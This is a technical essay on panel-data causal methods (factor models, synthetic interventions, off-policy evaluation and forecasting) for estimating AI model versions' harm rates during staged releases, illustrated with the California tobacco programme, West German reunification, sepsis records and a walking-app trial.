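The researchers argue that their method saves experiments. Testing D treatments on each of N groups takes N × D experiments. Their method takes 2N, because each group is tested only under a common treatment and one other treatment. With four prices and 25 groups, this meant 50 experiments instead of 100. A developer comparing one old version with one new version has D = 2, so both designs take 2N experiments and the method saves none. It would save more for a developer with several candidate versions, or one version with several safety settings.

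Synthetic interventions are also useful when a developer cannot randomise individual users. Farias, Moallemi and colleagues (2022) note in *Synthetically Controlled Bandits* that online platforms often have to treat a whole city or region as one unit because its users affect each other. They cite designs from Lyft and Uber that use weighted combinations of other units. An AI developer would face the same constraint if an employer wanted all its staff on one version, if a law delayed a release in some countries, or if users on different versions passed jailbreaks to each other.

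In such cases, a bad version harms an entire unit for as long as the experiment lasts. Farias and colleagues reduce this harm by deciding in each period whether the test unit gets the new treatment, based on the results so far. A harmful treatment then runs in only a small share of periods, but their method establishes only that it is worse, not by how much. This would be enough to stop a release, but a developer that also had to report the new version's harm rate would have very little data for estimating it.

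## California's tobacco programme: a new version as a change in loadings

Once a group has used the new version for several weeks, its own readings show how it responds, including any effect of a trait that other groups lack. Bai and Wang explain how to use those readings. They describe an intervention as a change in how strongly a unit responds to shocks that all units share, and one of their two test cases is the tobacco-control programme that California began in 1989. The applications to harm rates below are inferences from their model.

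### One set of factors, two sets of loadings

Xu's method models only the old version's outcome and takes the new version's outcome directly from the logs. Bai and Wang model both:

Y_it(d) = a_i(d) + λ_i(d)′f_t + e_it(d),

where d is the version. The factors are the same under both versions, but each group's intercept and loadings can change. In the three-group example, the release moves A's intercept from 10 to 20 and its loading from 2 to 0. The estimator has four steps, and the first two are the same as in Xu's method:

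1. Estimate the factors from the groups that stay on the old version.
2. Regress a switched group's readings from before the release on the factors to get its old intercept and loadings.
3. Do the same with its readings from after the release to get the new intercept and loadings.
4. Calculate the effect in week t as [a_i(new) − a_i(old)] + [λ_i(new) − λ_i(old)]′f_t.

Both regressions use the same estimated factors, so the effect does not depend on the factors' arbitrary scale. One switched group is enough if there are many donors and many weeks both before and after the release. We can then test whether the new version made any difference by testing whether the coefficients changed at the release, which statisticians call a *structural-break test*.

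Step 3 also gives a formula for the new version's own harm rate, a_i(new) + λ_i(new)′f_t. The developer can apply it to later weeks if it can forecast the factors. Xu's method has no equivalent. But the new loadings must stay constant after the release, so a safety patch in the third week would invalidate the estimate.

### The effect changes sign with the week

In the example, the new version's effect is 10 − 2f in group A, 20 − 10f in B and 15 − 6f in C, where f is the factor's value that week.

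| Factor | Effect in A | Effect in B | Effect in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10 | +20 | +15 |
| 1 | +8 | +10 | +9 |
| 2 | +6 | 0 | +3 |
| 3 | +4 | −10 | −3 |
| 5 | 0 | −30 | −15 |

The new version has a higher harm rate than the old one in quiet weeks and a lower rate in bad weeks. The difference changes sign at f = 5 in group A, 2 in B and 2.5 in C. If the three groups had equal traffic, the new version would have added an average of 9 harmful responses per 100,000 under the conditions of weeks 1 to 4, and removed 3 per 100,000 under those of week 5.

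A harm-rate comparison therefore depends on the weeks in which the developer made it, even with random assignment. A perfect randomised test would correctly show that the new version is safer in week 5 and less safe in week 4. Alongside the average effect, a developer should report the changes in intercept and loading, or the effect at several values of the factor.

The factor's scale is arbitrary, so "f = 2" means little to anyone outside the analysis. The developer can instead express the turning points as rates for C, a group still on the old version. C's old-version rate is 15 + 6f, so the new version is safer for B in any week when C's rate is above 27. For A, C's rate would have to be above 45, which is higher than it ever gets in the example. The figure of 45 assumes that the relationship stays linear well outside the data.

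### Why one week after release is not enough

In week 5, the factor is 3 and group B has a rate of 40 under the new version. All the developer learns about B's new coefficients is that a + 3λ = 40, and many pairs of values satisfy this equation:

| Possible change in B | New intercept | New loading | Rate at f = 3 | Rate at f = 1 | Effect at f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept doubles, loading vanishes | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | +10 |
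| Only the loading changes | 20 | 6.7 | 40 | 26.7 | −3.3 |
| Only the intercept changes | 10 | 10 | 40 | 20 | −10 |

In all three rows, the new version removes 10 harmful responses per 100,000 in week 5, but in a quieter week it could add 10 or remove 10. More users in group B would make the reading of 40 more precise but would not help to choose between the rows.

A second week helps only if the factor has a different value. If f falls to 1 in week 6 and B's reading is still 40, the first row is correct. If f stays at 3, the second reading gives the same equation as the first. Bai and Wang's proof therefore assumes that the factors vary enough both before and after the intervention. With r factors and an intercept, a group needs at least r + 1 weeks after the release, and in practice many more because of noise. If B produces 100,000 responses a week, counting error alone is about 6 per 100,000.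 Two weeks with factor values of 3 and 1 would then estimate the loading with a typical error of about 4.5. Ten weeks split evenly between those values would reduce the error to about 2.

Synthetic interventions need less time because they assume that a version changes the strength of each factor in the same way for every group. Under that assumption, the week-5 readings from A and B are enough to show that the new version doubles intercepts and removes the factor's effect. Bai and Wang let the change differ between groups, so estimating it for a group requires evidence from that group. The labelled replay described earlier could provide some of that evidence before the release.

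### Systematic and idiosyncratic effects

The difference between a group's two potential outcomes in one week has two parts. The *systematic effect*, from step 4, comes from the changes in intercept and loadings. The *idiosyncratic effect* is e_it(new) − e_it(old), the difference between the noise or local events the group would have had under each version.

We cannot identify the idiosyncratic effect for one group in one week, however much data we have. Suppose a jailbreak circulates only in group A in week 5 and raises its rate under the new version from 20 to 23. Without the jailbreak, the old version's rate would have been 16. If the jailbreak would have added 3 under the old version too, the new version's full effect is 23 − 19 = 4. If the old version would have blocked it, the effect is 23 − 16 = 7. If it would have added 9 under the old version, the effect is 23 − 25 = −2. The logs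 are identical in all three cases because group A did not use the old version that week.

Averages over many groups or weeks are easier to estimate because idiosyncratic differences tend to cancel out. If the new version were generally weaker against local jailbreaks, its readings would be higher on average, and the new intercept would include that increase.

In their March 2024 draft, Bai and Wang assumed the noise was the same under both treatments and so cancelled exactly. The 2026 paper drops this assumption and estimates only the systematic effect. This change matters for harm rates because two model versions produce different responses, so their counting errors would differ.

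The systematic effect is better for judging a version's lasting behaviour. If A produces 100,000 responses a week, a new-version rate of 20 has a counting error of about 4.5, which is larger than the effect of 4. Xu's estimate for that week includes all this error. With 20 weeks of data and a stable new loading, the fitted new-version rate would have an error of about 1 in a week when the factor is near its average. Mistakes in the estimated factor also matter less if the loading changes little, because they shift both fitted rates by similar amounts. But a local jailbreak causes real harm, so a developer that needs to know how much harm happened in week 5 should still use the logged count.

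### California and West Germany

Proposition 99, which California's voters passed in November 1988, raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and paid for anti-smoking education and advertising. *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, 2010) estimates the programme's effect on yearly cigarette sales per person. It compares California with a synthetic California, an average of Utah, Nevada, Montana, Colorado and Connecticut weighted to match California before the programme. By this estimate, the programme reduced sales by an average of almost 20 packs per person per year from 1989 to 2000, or about 25%. The reduction grew over time and reached 24 packs by 1997.

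To see whether chance could explain this result, they repeated the analysis for each of the 38 donor states as though it had adopted the programme. They then divided the size of each state's prediction errors after 1988 by their size before. The ratio was largest for California, which would happen with probability 1/39, or 0.026, if the programme had been assigned at random.

Bai and Wang used the same data but estimated the factors from all 38 donors. With either one or two factors, their estimates are close to those of synthetic control. The 95% intervals exclude zero in the years after the programme began and generally contain the synthetic control estimates.

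Bai and Wang's second case is the effect of the 1990 reunification on West Germany's GDP per person, with 16 other countries as donors. *Synthetic Control with Prediction Intervals*, an online tutorial, reports a synthetic control estimate of an average loss of $1,668 per person over 1991–2003, with the yearly loss reaching $3,465 by 2003. Bai and Wang's estimates follow synthetic control closely until 2000 and then differ slightly. Their intervals exclude zero in most years.

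The tests of how the coefficients changed differ much more between the two cases:

| | California | West Germany |
|---|---|---|
| t-statistic for a changed intercept, one factor | 1.38 | 11.81 |
| t-statistic for a changed intercept, two factors | 0.10 | 6.23 |
| First year after the intervention | 1989 | 1991 |
| Year of the strongest break, one factor | 1984 | 1993 |

For California, there is little evidence that the intercept changed, so the estimated effect comes mainly from the loading. This fits an effect that grew over the years, because if a state responds more strongly to a national decline in smoking, its smoking rate falls further below that of other states as the decline continues. The intercept clearly changed in West Germany, but with only 12 years of data after California's programme began, the test could easily miss a moderate change there.

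The test that searches for a break at any date finds the strongest evidence for California in 1984, five years before the programme took effect, which is a problem for the causal interpretation. A test at 1989 also rejects stable coefficients, but a break in 1984 could produce that result too. In the 2024 draft, which used two factors, the strongest break was in 1993. Bai and Wang reasonably treat these tests as support for letting the loadings change, but the tests do not show that the programme caused the change. Abadie and colleagues note that California's sales had already begun to diverge from those of other states in the late 1970s.

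Agreement with synthetic control does not remove this doubt, because both methods use the same donor states and assume that California's earlier relationship to them would have continued without the programme. If that relationship was already changing, both estimates of Proposition 99's effect would include some of the older trend. A developer could run the same search on its own panel and would have reason to be suspicious if the strongest break came well before the release.

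These same data failed Agarwal and colleagues' subspace test, because the states' sales after 1988 showed patterns absent before. New patterns are also a problem for Bai and Wang's method. If a factor first becomes active after the intervention, the earlier data cannot show how strongly the treated unit would have responded to it. Similarly, if a new kind of jailbreak appears a week after a release, the logs of a switched group would not show how the old version would have handled it in that group.

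Francis, in *A Replication of "Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method"*, pointed out that the German GDP series was in current dollars, although the original study had labelled it as 2002 dollars. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller accepted the correction in a 2025 *Erratum* and said that it changes the interpretation of the results but not the validity of the analysis. Bai and Wang use the same series, so part of the trend that their factor captures is inflation, and the dollar losses in different years are not in the same units. Francis also objects that the original study left out donor countries that did badly in the 1990s, which could exaggerate Germany's loss.

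### How reliable the intervals are

Bai and Wang tested their intervals on simulated panels with one treated unit and two factors. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true effect in 91.1% to 93.1% of runs with 20 donors, and in 93.4% to 94.9% of runs with 100 donors.

These results are good, but the simulated data were easier to work with than most real data. The loadings changed only at the intervention, the noise was independent from one period to the next, and the intervention did not affect the noise. Even the shortest panels had 29 periods before the intervention and 21 after it, compared with 19 and 12 in the California data. A developer with weekly logs would need about five months after a release to collect 21 readings, and might have replaced the version by then. Daily readings would arrive sooner, but 21 days might include only one or two large shocks.

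### When the release changes the factors

So far, the factors have been the same for every group. Bai and Wang also consider interventions that change the factors themselves, so that the outcome becomes λ_i(d)′f_t(d) plus noise. For example, a new version might attract a jailbreak that works on no other version, and its use would rise and fall in a pattern the other versions don't share.

If many groups have switched, the developer can estimate the new factors from them. Principal component analysis of the switched groups' readings after the release gives λ_i(new)′f_t(new). The donors' factors and the switched groups' old loadings give λ_i(old)′f_t(old), and the difference between the two products is the systematic effect. The developer can identify this total but can't split it between changed loadings and changed factors, because the scale of the new factors is also arbitrary. In simulations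 with 20 to 100 treated units, the 95% intervals contained the true effect 92.0% to 94.8% of the time.

This analysis is not possible if only a few groups have switched. Suppose the new jailbreak adds 0, 6, 2 and 0 harmful responses per 100,000 over four weeks. That pattern could be noise if it appears in one group, but it is clearly a shared shock if 40 groups all show it to different degrees.

Bai and Wang therefore restrict how the factors can change when there are few treated units. They assume f_t(new) = f_t(old) + Δ, where Δ is the same in every period. The shift then adds a constant, λ_i(new)′Δ, to a group's rate, which the regression includes in the new intercept. They also allow f_t(new) = A f_t(old) + Δ, where A is a fixed matrix, because the regression can absorb A into the new loadings. The original four steps still give the right total under either restriction, but neither allows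 for a jailbreak that follows its own pattern over time. West Germany's changed intercept could reflect such a constant shift or a direct change in the country.

Both versions of the panel model assume that the release doesn't change the donors' factors. This assumption fails if the release is large enough to change what all users ask for. Suppose the factor would have been 2 in week 5, but publicity about the new version prompts risky questions from everyone and raises it to 3. C's rate then rises from 27 to 33, although C is still on the old version. The developer correctly finds that, under the conditions of week 5, the new version is worse than the old one by 4 in A and better by 10 in B. But without the release, the old version's rates would have been 14 in A and 40 in B. The release as a whole therefore added 6 harmful responses per 100,000 in A, none in B and 6 in C.

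Abadie and colleagues had a similar concern about California. If Proposition 99 also turned people in other states against smoking, sales in the donor states would have fallen too, and the estimated effect would be too small. Bai and Wang consider shared factors most plausible when the treated group is a small part of the population. A quiet release to a few users would keep the donors' factors close to their normal values, but it would not show how a full release changes what everyone asks.

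If every group switches at once, there are no donors from which to estimate the factors. Beyhum (2024), in *Counterfactuals in factor models*, estimates them from a panel of other variables that respond to the same shocks. A developer could try this with the weekly share of users' opening messages on each risky topic, since users write those messages before the model replies. In the earlier example, where all three groups switched in week 5, the developer could use these shares to estimate the missing value of f, and from it the rates the old version would have had that week. This would work only if the opening messages responded to the factor the same way before and after the release. The estimated factor would also include any rise in risky questions that the release caused.

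## Sepsis records: when the version changes what users do next

A new version's responses can also change what people ask next, for example by prompting a riskier question. *Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data* (2025) defines a *carryover effect* as any influence of earlier treatments on an outcome beyond the immediate effect of the current one. The panel models described so far omit carryover effects because they let a group's harm rate depend on the version it is using that week but not on earlier versions.

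Doctors who treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, face a similar problem because the fluid a patient gets now affects the patient's condition hours later, and therefore the next treatment decision. In *Off-policy Evaluation in Doubly Inhomogeneous Environments*, Bian, Shi and colleagues (2023) developed a method for such records that adds this carryover to a panel model. They did not test it on AI logs, so what follows about model versions is inference.

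### A version that looks safer on old conversations

Suppose every conversation has two user messages, each either ordinary or risky, and only responses to risky messages do harm. The harm rate for those responses is 100 per 100,000 with the old version and 60 per 100,000 with the new one. The new version's replies invite further questions, while the old version's close the topic, so 30% of users send a risky second message with the new version, compared with 10% with the old.

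| | Old version, live | New version, replayed | New version, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| First message: share that is risky | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| First response: harm rate | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Second message: share that is risky | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Second response: harm rate | 10 | 6 | 18 |
| Harm rate over both responses | 10 | 6 | 12 |

In live use, the new version raises the harm rate from 10 to 12, but a replay using second messages from conversations with the old version would suggest a drop to 6. The new version is safer on every risky message, yet it does more harm overall if more than about 23% of users send a risky second message.

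Regression has the same problem. Controlling for the user's message removes the part of the version's effect that works through that message, but without that control, an analyst may mistake differences between users for an effect of the version.

Simulating several turns did not improve Williams and colleagues' forecasts, perhaps because users reacted similarly to neighbouring versions or because the simulation did not capture their reactions. Fixed conversation histories can also affect how the model itself responds. According to *CONFETTI* (2025), a test of how well models call software functions during a conversation, a model can pick up the style of the earlier replies it sees, which inflates its scores on later turns. A new version that continues a conversation after several cautious replies from the old one might likewise be more cautious than usual.

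### Judging one policy by another's records

*Off-policy evaluation* means using data gathered under one decision rule to estimate how well another would perform. A decision rule, or *policy*, gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far and the action is the response. The old version is the policy that produced the data, and the new version is the *target policy*.

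The simplest estimators reweight the logged outcomes. If the target policy would choose a logged action three times as often as the old policy did, that action's outcome counts three times. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) used this method on 280 rated responses from a health-coaching chatbot to compare rules for when the chatbot should use tools such as web search. Always using a tool scored higher overall than never using one (0.304 against 0.044), but it did worse for users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities.

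The study had only seven users, and the overall gain depends on how the score weights different kinds of user. On the unweighted score for tool results and engagement, always using a tool did worse (0.229 against 0.328). Ozolcer and Bae evaluate each turn separately and make no claim about long-run effects. Reweighting whole conversations would require multiplying the weights across turns. A weight of 3 on each of five turns becomes 243, so a few conversations could dominate the estimate.

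### A panel model with a next state

Bian and colleagues avoid these products of weights by modelling what each action leads to. In period t, person i is in a recorded state o, such as a set of clinical measurements, and receives action a. The model gives the probability of each combination of *reward* (the outcome being measured) and next state:

p(reward, next state) = c₁ p_i + c₂ p_t + c₃ p₀(· | o, a).

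The weights c₁, c₂ and c₃ add up to 1. The distribution p_i is specific to the person, p_t is specific to the period, and p₀ depends on the current state and action but is the same for everyone. Taking the average reward gives

R_it = α_i + ξ_t + r(O_it, A_it) + e_it,

which is the additive panel model plus a term for the state and action. Carryover enters through the state, because today's action changes tomorrow's state and therefore later rewards.

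This form also limits how long an action can matter. Each action affects the next state only with weight c₃, so its influence k periods later is roughly proportional to c₃ᵏ. With c₃ = 0.5, only about a thousandth of the influence remains after ten periods. This may be realistic for a dose of fluid, but a user who gets into the habit of asking a chatbot for medical advice could keep it for years.

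To estimate a person's expected reward in a given period under the target policy, Bian and colleagues work backwards from that period:

1. Regress rewards on a person effect, a period effect and a smooth function of the current state and action. This gives the expected reward of each action in each state.
2. For each recorded state, average those expected rewards over the actions that the target policy would choose there.
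3. Regress these averages on the state and action one period earlier, with new person and period effects.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, going back one more period each time, until the first period.
5. Average the last function over the target policy's choices in the person's first recorded state.

In the two-turn example, the new version's expected harm rate on the second message is 60 if the message is risky and 0 if it is ordinary. An inviting first reply leads to a risky second message 30% of the time, so the expected harm rate on the second turn is 18. Averaging this with the first turn's rate of 6 gives the correct answer, 12.

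Bian and colleagues prove that the expected reward stays additive at every step back, so each regression can pool all the people and periods available at that step.

### Four targets and how fast they improve

The method can estimate the average reward overall, for one person, for one period, or for one person in one period. With N people and T periods, and leaving aside logarithmic factors, the errors shrink at these rates:

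| Target | Rate | 50 groups, 52 weeks | 10,000 users, 10 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 1/√(NT) | 0.020 | 0.003 |
| One person | 1/√T | 0.139 | 0.316 |
| One period | 1/√N | 0.141 | 0.010 |
| One person in one period | 1/√min(N, T) | 0.141 | 0.316 |

The numbers measure relative precision, not errors in a harm rate. Adding users to ten weeks of logs makes the overall estimate more precise but does little to improve the estimate of any single user's effect, which still comes from ten readings.

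The additive model assumes that, in a given state, an action has the same effect on the immediate reward for every person and period. Bian and colleagues describe two ways to relax this assumption. One lets the person and period effects depend on the action, much as Bai and Wang let a group's intercept depend on the version. The other replaces α_i + ξ_t with the interactive term λ_i′f_t. Backward induction still works with the interactive term if each step back preserves the model's form, which they have to assume. Their convergence rates are for the additive model. They offer a diagnostic for choosing between the two models.

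### How the method did in simulations

Bian and colleagues first tested their method on D4RL, a standard collection of simulated robots and mazes, after adding artificial person and period effects to the rewards. With 20 people and 20 periods, their method had the smallest error in 49 of 64 comparisons, though many of the margins were small. In one maze, its squared error for individual people was 0.45, against 0.49 for a method that treats everyone alike. The added person effects had a variance of about 0.5, so both methods missed most of the differences between people.

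A second set of simulations broke the additive assumption on purpose, with 40 people and 40 periods. In each cell below, the additive method's mean squared error comes first and the simple method's second:

| What breaks the assumption | Overall | One person | One period | One person in one period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state switches between regimes | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.48 / 1.40 | 0.17 / 0.85 | 3.54 / 4.02 |
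| Next state has interactive effects | 0.66 / 0.01 | 0.73 / 1.26 | 0.10 / 1.26 | 1.78 / 3.06 |
| Reward has interactive effects | 0.41 / 0.04 | 0.51 / 0.51 | 0.07 / 0.37 | 4.65 / 4.36 |
| Both are interactive | 0.03 / 0.02 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.05 / 0.08 | 9.00 / 8.37 |

The additive method was usually better for single periods and, in the first two settings, for single people too. It was never better for the overall average, and was far worse in the second and third settings. A developer who wants one overall harm rate should therefore also run a simple method, and should worry if the two estimates disagree.

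### Fluid doses in intensive care

The sepsis records come from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. Bian and colleagues used patients with 20 treatment stages. The action was whether the dose of intravenous fluid was above or below the median, and the outcome was the SOFA score, which rises as organs fail. They also included sex, age, weight, other illnesses and a measure of inflammation.

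The estimated average SOFA score was 7.26 if doctors always gave the high dose and 6.85 if they always gave the low dose. Earlier studies also favour the low dose. The best result, 6.51, came from a tailored rule that gave the high dose only to patients whose score was 11 or more.

Nobody treated patients by these three rules, so there is no true value to compare with the estimates. Bian and colleagues also report the averages without confidence intervals. Doctors may have given more fluid to patients who were getting worse in ways that the records don't show, which would make the high dose look more harmful than it is. The person effect can account for a constant difference in severity, but not for a decline during the stay.

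A later test on the same database was less favourable. Yu, Peng and colleagues (2024), a team that included two of the original researchers, call the additive assumption restrictive in *Two-way Deconfounder for Off-policy Evaluation in Causal Reinforcement Learning* and replace it with a neural network that lets person and period effects interact. They used data from 3,707 patients, with 25 possible treatments and the change in SOFA score as the outcome. One of the two additive estimators gave nearly the same value to all four policies they compared, and the other did too badly to appear on the same graph.

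The treatments and outcome were different, so this does not refute the first ranking, but it suggests that the method's results depend heavily on such choices. The neural network was not clearly better at prediction either, with an error of 0.251 against 0.252 for a standard model without hidden person or period effects.

### Carryover during a staged release

In a staged release, carryover changes how to interpret the new version's rate, but it does not affect the imputed old-version rate as long as the donor groups have never used the new version. A group's first week on the new version mostly shows how that version handles habits users formed on the old one, and the rate may be quite different by the tenth week. A group that has gone back to the old version is a poor donor because its users may have kept habits they formed on the new one.

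*Synthetic Blips* (Agarwal, Saha and colleagues, 2022) extends the factor model to sequences of treatments. With two versions and ten weeks, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences, and applying synthetic interventions directly would require enough donors for each one. If each week's treatment instead adds a separate effect to later outcomes, the number of donors needed grows only in proportion to the number of treatments times the number of weeks, here 20. This reduction matters most when groups move back and forth between versions. If each group switches at most once, from the old version to the new, there are only 11 possible sequences.

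Past outcomes can also influence both the next outcome and the decision to treat. Zhang (2026), in *Causal Inference under Dynamic Selection and Latent Heterogeneity*, matches treated and untreated units with similar recent outcomes and similar long histories. The long histories are useful because carryover fades while lasting traits keep affecting outcomes. American family-planning programmes, for example, were more likely to start in counties with high recent fertility. For these programmes, the method estimated larger falls in fertility than difference-in-differences did, and the gap grew over time.

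### Responses that the logs do not contain

Off-policy evaluation can estimate the effect of an action only if the action appears in the data. Yu and colleagues call this requirement *coverage*, and the bound on their method's error grows as the situations and actions the target policy would produce become rarer in the logs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls it *positivity* and lists it with two other standard assumptions. *Consistency* means that an action has the same effect whichever policy chose it. *Sequential ignorability* means that, given the recorded history, nothing unrecorded influences both the choice of action and the outcome.

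Ignorability is more plausible for AI logs than for hospital records. A doctor may act on how pale a patient looks, which the record may not mention, but a model's response depends only on its inputs, its settings and random sampling, all of which the developer can record. But the analysis has to use that full context, not just a few labels.

Coverage is much harder. A language model rarely writes the same long response twice, so a developer would have to sort responses into a few kinds, such as refusals, partial answers and full answers. Consistency then requires that a partial answer from the new version affect users the same way as one from the old version. *Estimating Dynamic Infinitesimal Policy Effects under Sequential Unconfoundedness* (2026) recommends evaluating only small changes to the existing policy, which avoids many of these difficulties. That approach would suit a slightly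 higher refusal rate better than a new model with new tools.

In the two-turn example, the old version never gave inviting replies, so its logs don't show how users would react to them. Replay measures the new version's harm rate of 60 on risky messages, but not the share of users, 30%, who would send a risky message after an inviting reply. If the old version had given inviting replies in 5% of 100,000 conversations, chosen at random, the developer could have estimated that share to within about 1.3 percentage points. Users' reactions are far more common than harmful responses, so measuring them takes much less data. The developer could then combine the reactions from the logs with the harm rate from the replay, assuming that users react the same way to both versions' invitations.

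### Fixed traits and common shocks

The hidden person effects in Bian and colleagues' model represent fixed traits, such as education, and the period effects represent shared conditions, such as holidays. Neither can depend on the actions. The model therefore allows a new version to change a user's next message, which is part of the recorded state, but not the user's underlying trust in the AI. It also excludes hidden shocks specific to both a person and a period, such as a jailbreak that circulates in one online community for a week.

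Yu and colleagues' method makes similar assumptions, and they tested it with hidden influences that vary by both person and period. In one simulation, the method performed well until the assumption failed completely. In another, which modelled tumour growth, it outperformed the competing methods only when the assumption held exactly.

People's responses can also change through repetition. *Doubly Inhomogeneous Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2022) discusses a health app for trainee doctors, who may respond less to its prompts as the year goes on. The paper's method groups people who currently behave alike, finds the most recent change in each group's behaviour, and learns only from the data after that change, rather than assuming that people's traits are fixed. If a release itself changes how people behave, a developer using this method would have to discard the earlier logs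 and start again with data from the new version.

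## A mobile-health study: forecasting beyond the last logged week

In most of the cases so far, the period of interest had already happened. Xu could estimate national shifts in turnout from the donor states, and a developer in a staged release can estimate this week's shock from the groups still on the old version. A developer deciding whether to release a version next week has no data from that week for any group or version, and so has to forecast the factors.

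*Counterfactual Forecasting for Panel Data* (Deb, Dwivedi and Basu, 2025) adds forecasting to the factor model and tries it on HeartSteps, a trial of a phone app that prompts people to walk. The outcome was step counts, so anything below about harm rates is inference.

### Factors that follow a rule over time

In the models described so far, nothing links one week's factor values to the next. Deb and colleagues add a link:

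f_t = Φ f_{t−1} + η_t.

The matrix Φ sets how much of each factor carries over into the next period, and η_t is a new, unpredictable shock. This is a first-order *vector autoregression*. It treats the factors as departures from a long-run average and assumes that they are *stationary*, meaning that every shock eventually fades and the pattern of variation stays the same over time. With a single factor, Φ is one number, φ. If φ is 0.5, half of this week's departure remains next week and a quarter the week after.

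The method, called FOCUS, has four steps:

1. Pick one treatment and treat every cell under the other as missing. For each pair of periods, average the product of the two outcomes over the units that have both. The leading eigenvectors of the resulting table give the factors.
2. Regress each unit's available outcomes on the factors to get its loadings.
3. Regress each period's factors on those of the period before to get Φ.
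4. Forecast unit i's outcome h periods after the last one, T, as λ_i′Φ^h f_T.

A developer could run these steps once for each version and subtract one forecast from the other. But the new version's panel must contain real outcomes, so this is possible only after a staged release has run for some time.

### What a forecast adds to the example

Suppose the factor in the three-group example has a long-run average of 1, φ is 0.5, and a typical new shock has size 1. In week 4 the factor is at its average, so the forecast for week 5 is also 1, and C's forecast old-version rate is 21. The factor actually reaches 3, and C's rate is 33. The forecast is no better than repeating week 4's reading. Its 95% range is about 21 ± 12, which puts the true rate at the upper edge.

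That range matters for the release decision because, in C, the new version adds 9 harmful responses per 100,000 if the factor is 1 but removes 3 per 100,000 if the factor is 3. A developer who treated 21 as certain would have withheld a version that was safer for C that week.

The forecast is more useful after a shock has arrived. At the end of week 5, repeating the last reading would give 33 for every later week. The autoregression instead brings C's old-version rate back towards 21, at a speed that depends on φ:

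| Weeks ahead | Forecast if φ = 0.5 | Typical error | Forecast if φ = 0.9 | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.0 | 6.0 | 31.8 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 24.0 | 6.7 | 30.7 | 8.1 |
| 4 | 21.8 | 6.9 | 28.9 | 10.4 |
| 8 | 21.0 | 6.9 | 26.2 | 12.4 |

A developer with three months of weekly logs could hardly tell the two columns apart. With 13 weeks and a true φ of 0.5, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.24, so its 95% interval runs from almost 0 to almost 1. Adding user groups helps little because they all share the same 13 factor values.

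### How the error depends on the horizon

Deb and colleagues prove that with N units and T periods, the forecast error is at most of the order

1/min(√N, √T) + h‖Φ‖^{h−1} (1/N + 1/√T),

where ‖Φ‖ measures the size of Φ. The part before the plus sign comes from estimating the factors and loadings, and the rest from estimating Φ. If φ is 0.5, the multiplier hφ^{h−1} is 1 for the first two weeks and falls to 0.5 by the fourth. If φ is 0.9, it climbs to almost 4 at nine or ten weeks before it starts to fall.

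The bound measures the forecast's distance from λ_i′Φ^h f_T, the average outcome given everything up to period T. It falls far ahead because the forecast and this target both approach the long-run average. Distant weeks are not easier to predict, since neither the forecast nor the target includes the shocks that arrive after period T. The paper's 95% confidence intervals have the same target. In the example, a very long history would shrink the interval for week 5 to the single value 21, but the rate that week would still be 33.

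A developer therefore has to add the variance of future shocks. With one factor, this variance is λ_i²σ²(1 + φ² + … + φ^{2(h−1)}), where σ is the typical size of a shock. The typical errors in the table come from this formula and leave out counting error and events that affect only one group.

The simulations also score forecasts against the predictable average. They cover four kinds of artificial panel with 64 units and 32 to 256 periods. In all four, FOCUS had a lower average error than both mSSA, which assumes that factors follow fixed patterns such as trends and cycles, and SyNBEATS, a neural network. Every design included an autoregressive part, which suits FOCUS. In the design that mixed the autoregressive part with cycles, FOCUS's advantage over SyNBEATS was less consistent.

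### The walking prompts

HeartSteps followed 37 inactive adults for six weeks. Up to five times a day, about two and a half hours apart, the app decided at random whether to send a prompt, according to *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*. Deb and colleagues used the logarithm of one plus the number of steps each person took in the next 30 minutes, and counted a cell as missing if the person got no prompt. They dropped one user who got few prompts, fitted seven factors, and trained on the first 100 to 200 time slots. They then forecast five slots (one day) ahead.

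The study forecasts the day's fifth slot because that slot's factors were related to those of the fourth. In 170 slots of data, one factor from the fourth slot and one from the fifth had a correlation of 0.62. Each slot has seven factors, which makes 49 such pairs, and with only 34 days of data, the largest correlation would typically reach about 0.4 by chance alone. The relation is therefore probably real but weaker than 0.62 suggests.

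FOCUS was closer than mSSA to the true step count for most users, and its advantage grew with more training data. Deb and colleagues plot these errors without giving the averages, so the size of the improvement is unclear. SyNBEATS could not run on data with so many gaps. Deb and colleagues also did not compare FOCUS with a simple rule, such as each user's average so far. This is a serious omission because the previous version's rate was a good forecast in OpenAI's study.

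Two other details weaken the result. The forecasting formula takes the relation between slots four and five of the same day and uses it to predict the next day's slot five from the current day's slot five. But Deb and colleagues assume that steps at slot four do not depend on slot five of the day before, so little should carry over from one day to the next. They also scored only users who took at least one step. A forecast of the average tends to be too low for such users, and most errors were indeed negative for both methods. A developer who scored only the cells with at least one harmful response would create the same bias.

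Stationarity is doubtful even in this short trial. *Testing the Effects of App-Based Motivational Messages on Physical Activity*, the protocol for a later trial, reports that HeartSteps prompts raised step counts by 24% on average but that the effect did not last the full six weeks. A slow decline like this barely affects a forecast for tomorrow, but it would add up over the several weeks of forecasts that a release decision needs.

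### School terms, news events and new features

An autoregression can predict how a shock fades but not when the next one will arrive, though the calendar can sometimes be used to predict that. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) found that students' questions to an AI assistant peaked before midterm and final exams and fell during the autumn break. Introductory and advanced courses had different patterns, which is consistent with their having different loadings on the same calendar. The news site Futurism reported a similar drop in wider ChatGPT use, from 79.6 billion tokens (word fragments) a day in May to 36.7 billion in June, when American schools typically close. The figures come from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to AI models. A fall in volume doesn't by itself mean that the harm rate fell, but it changes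 the mix of users if students account for much of it.

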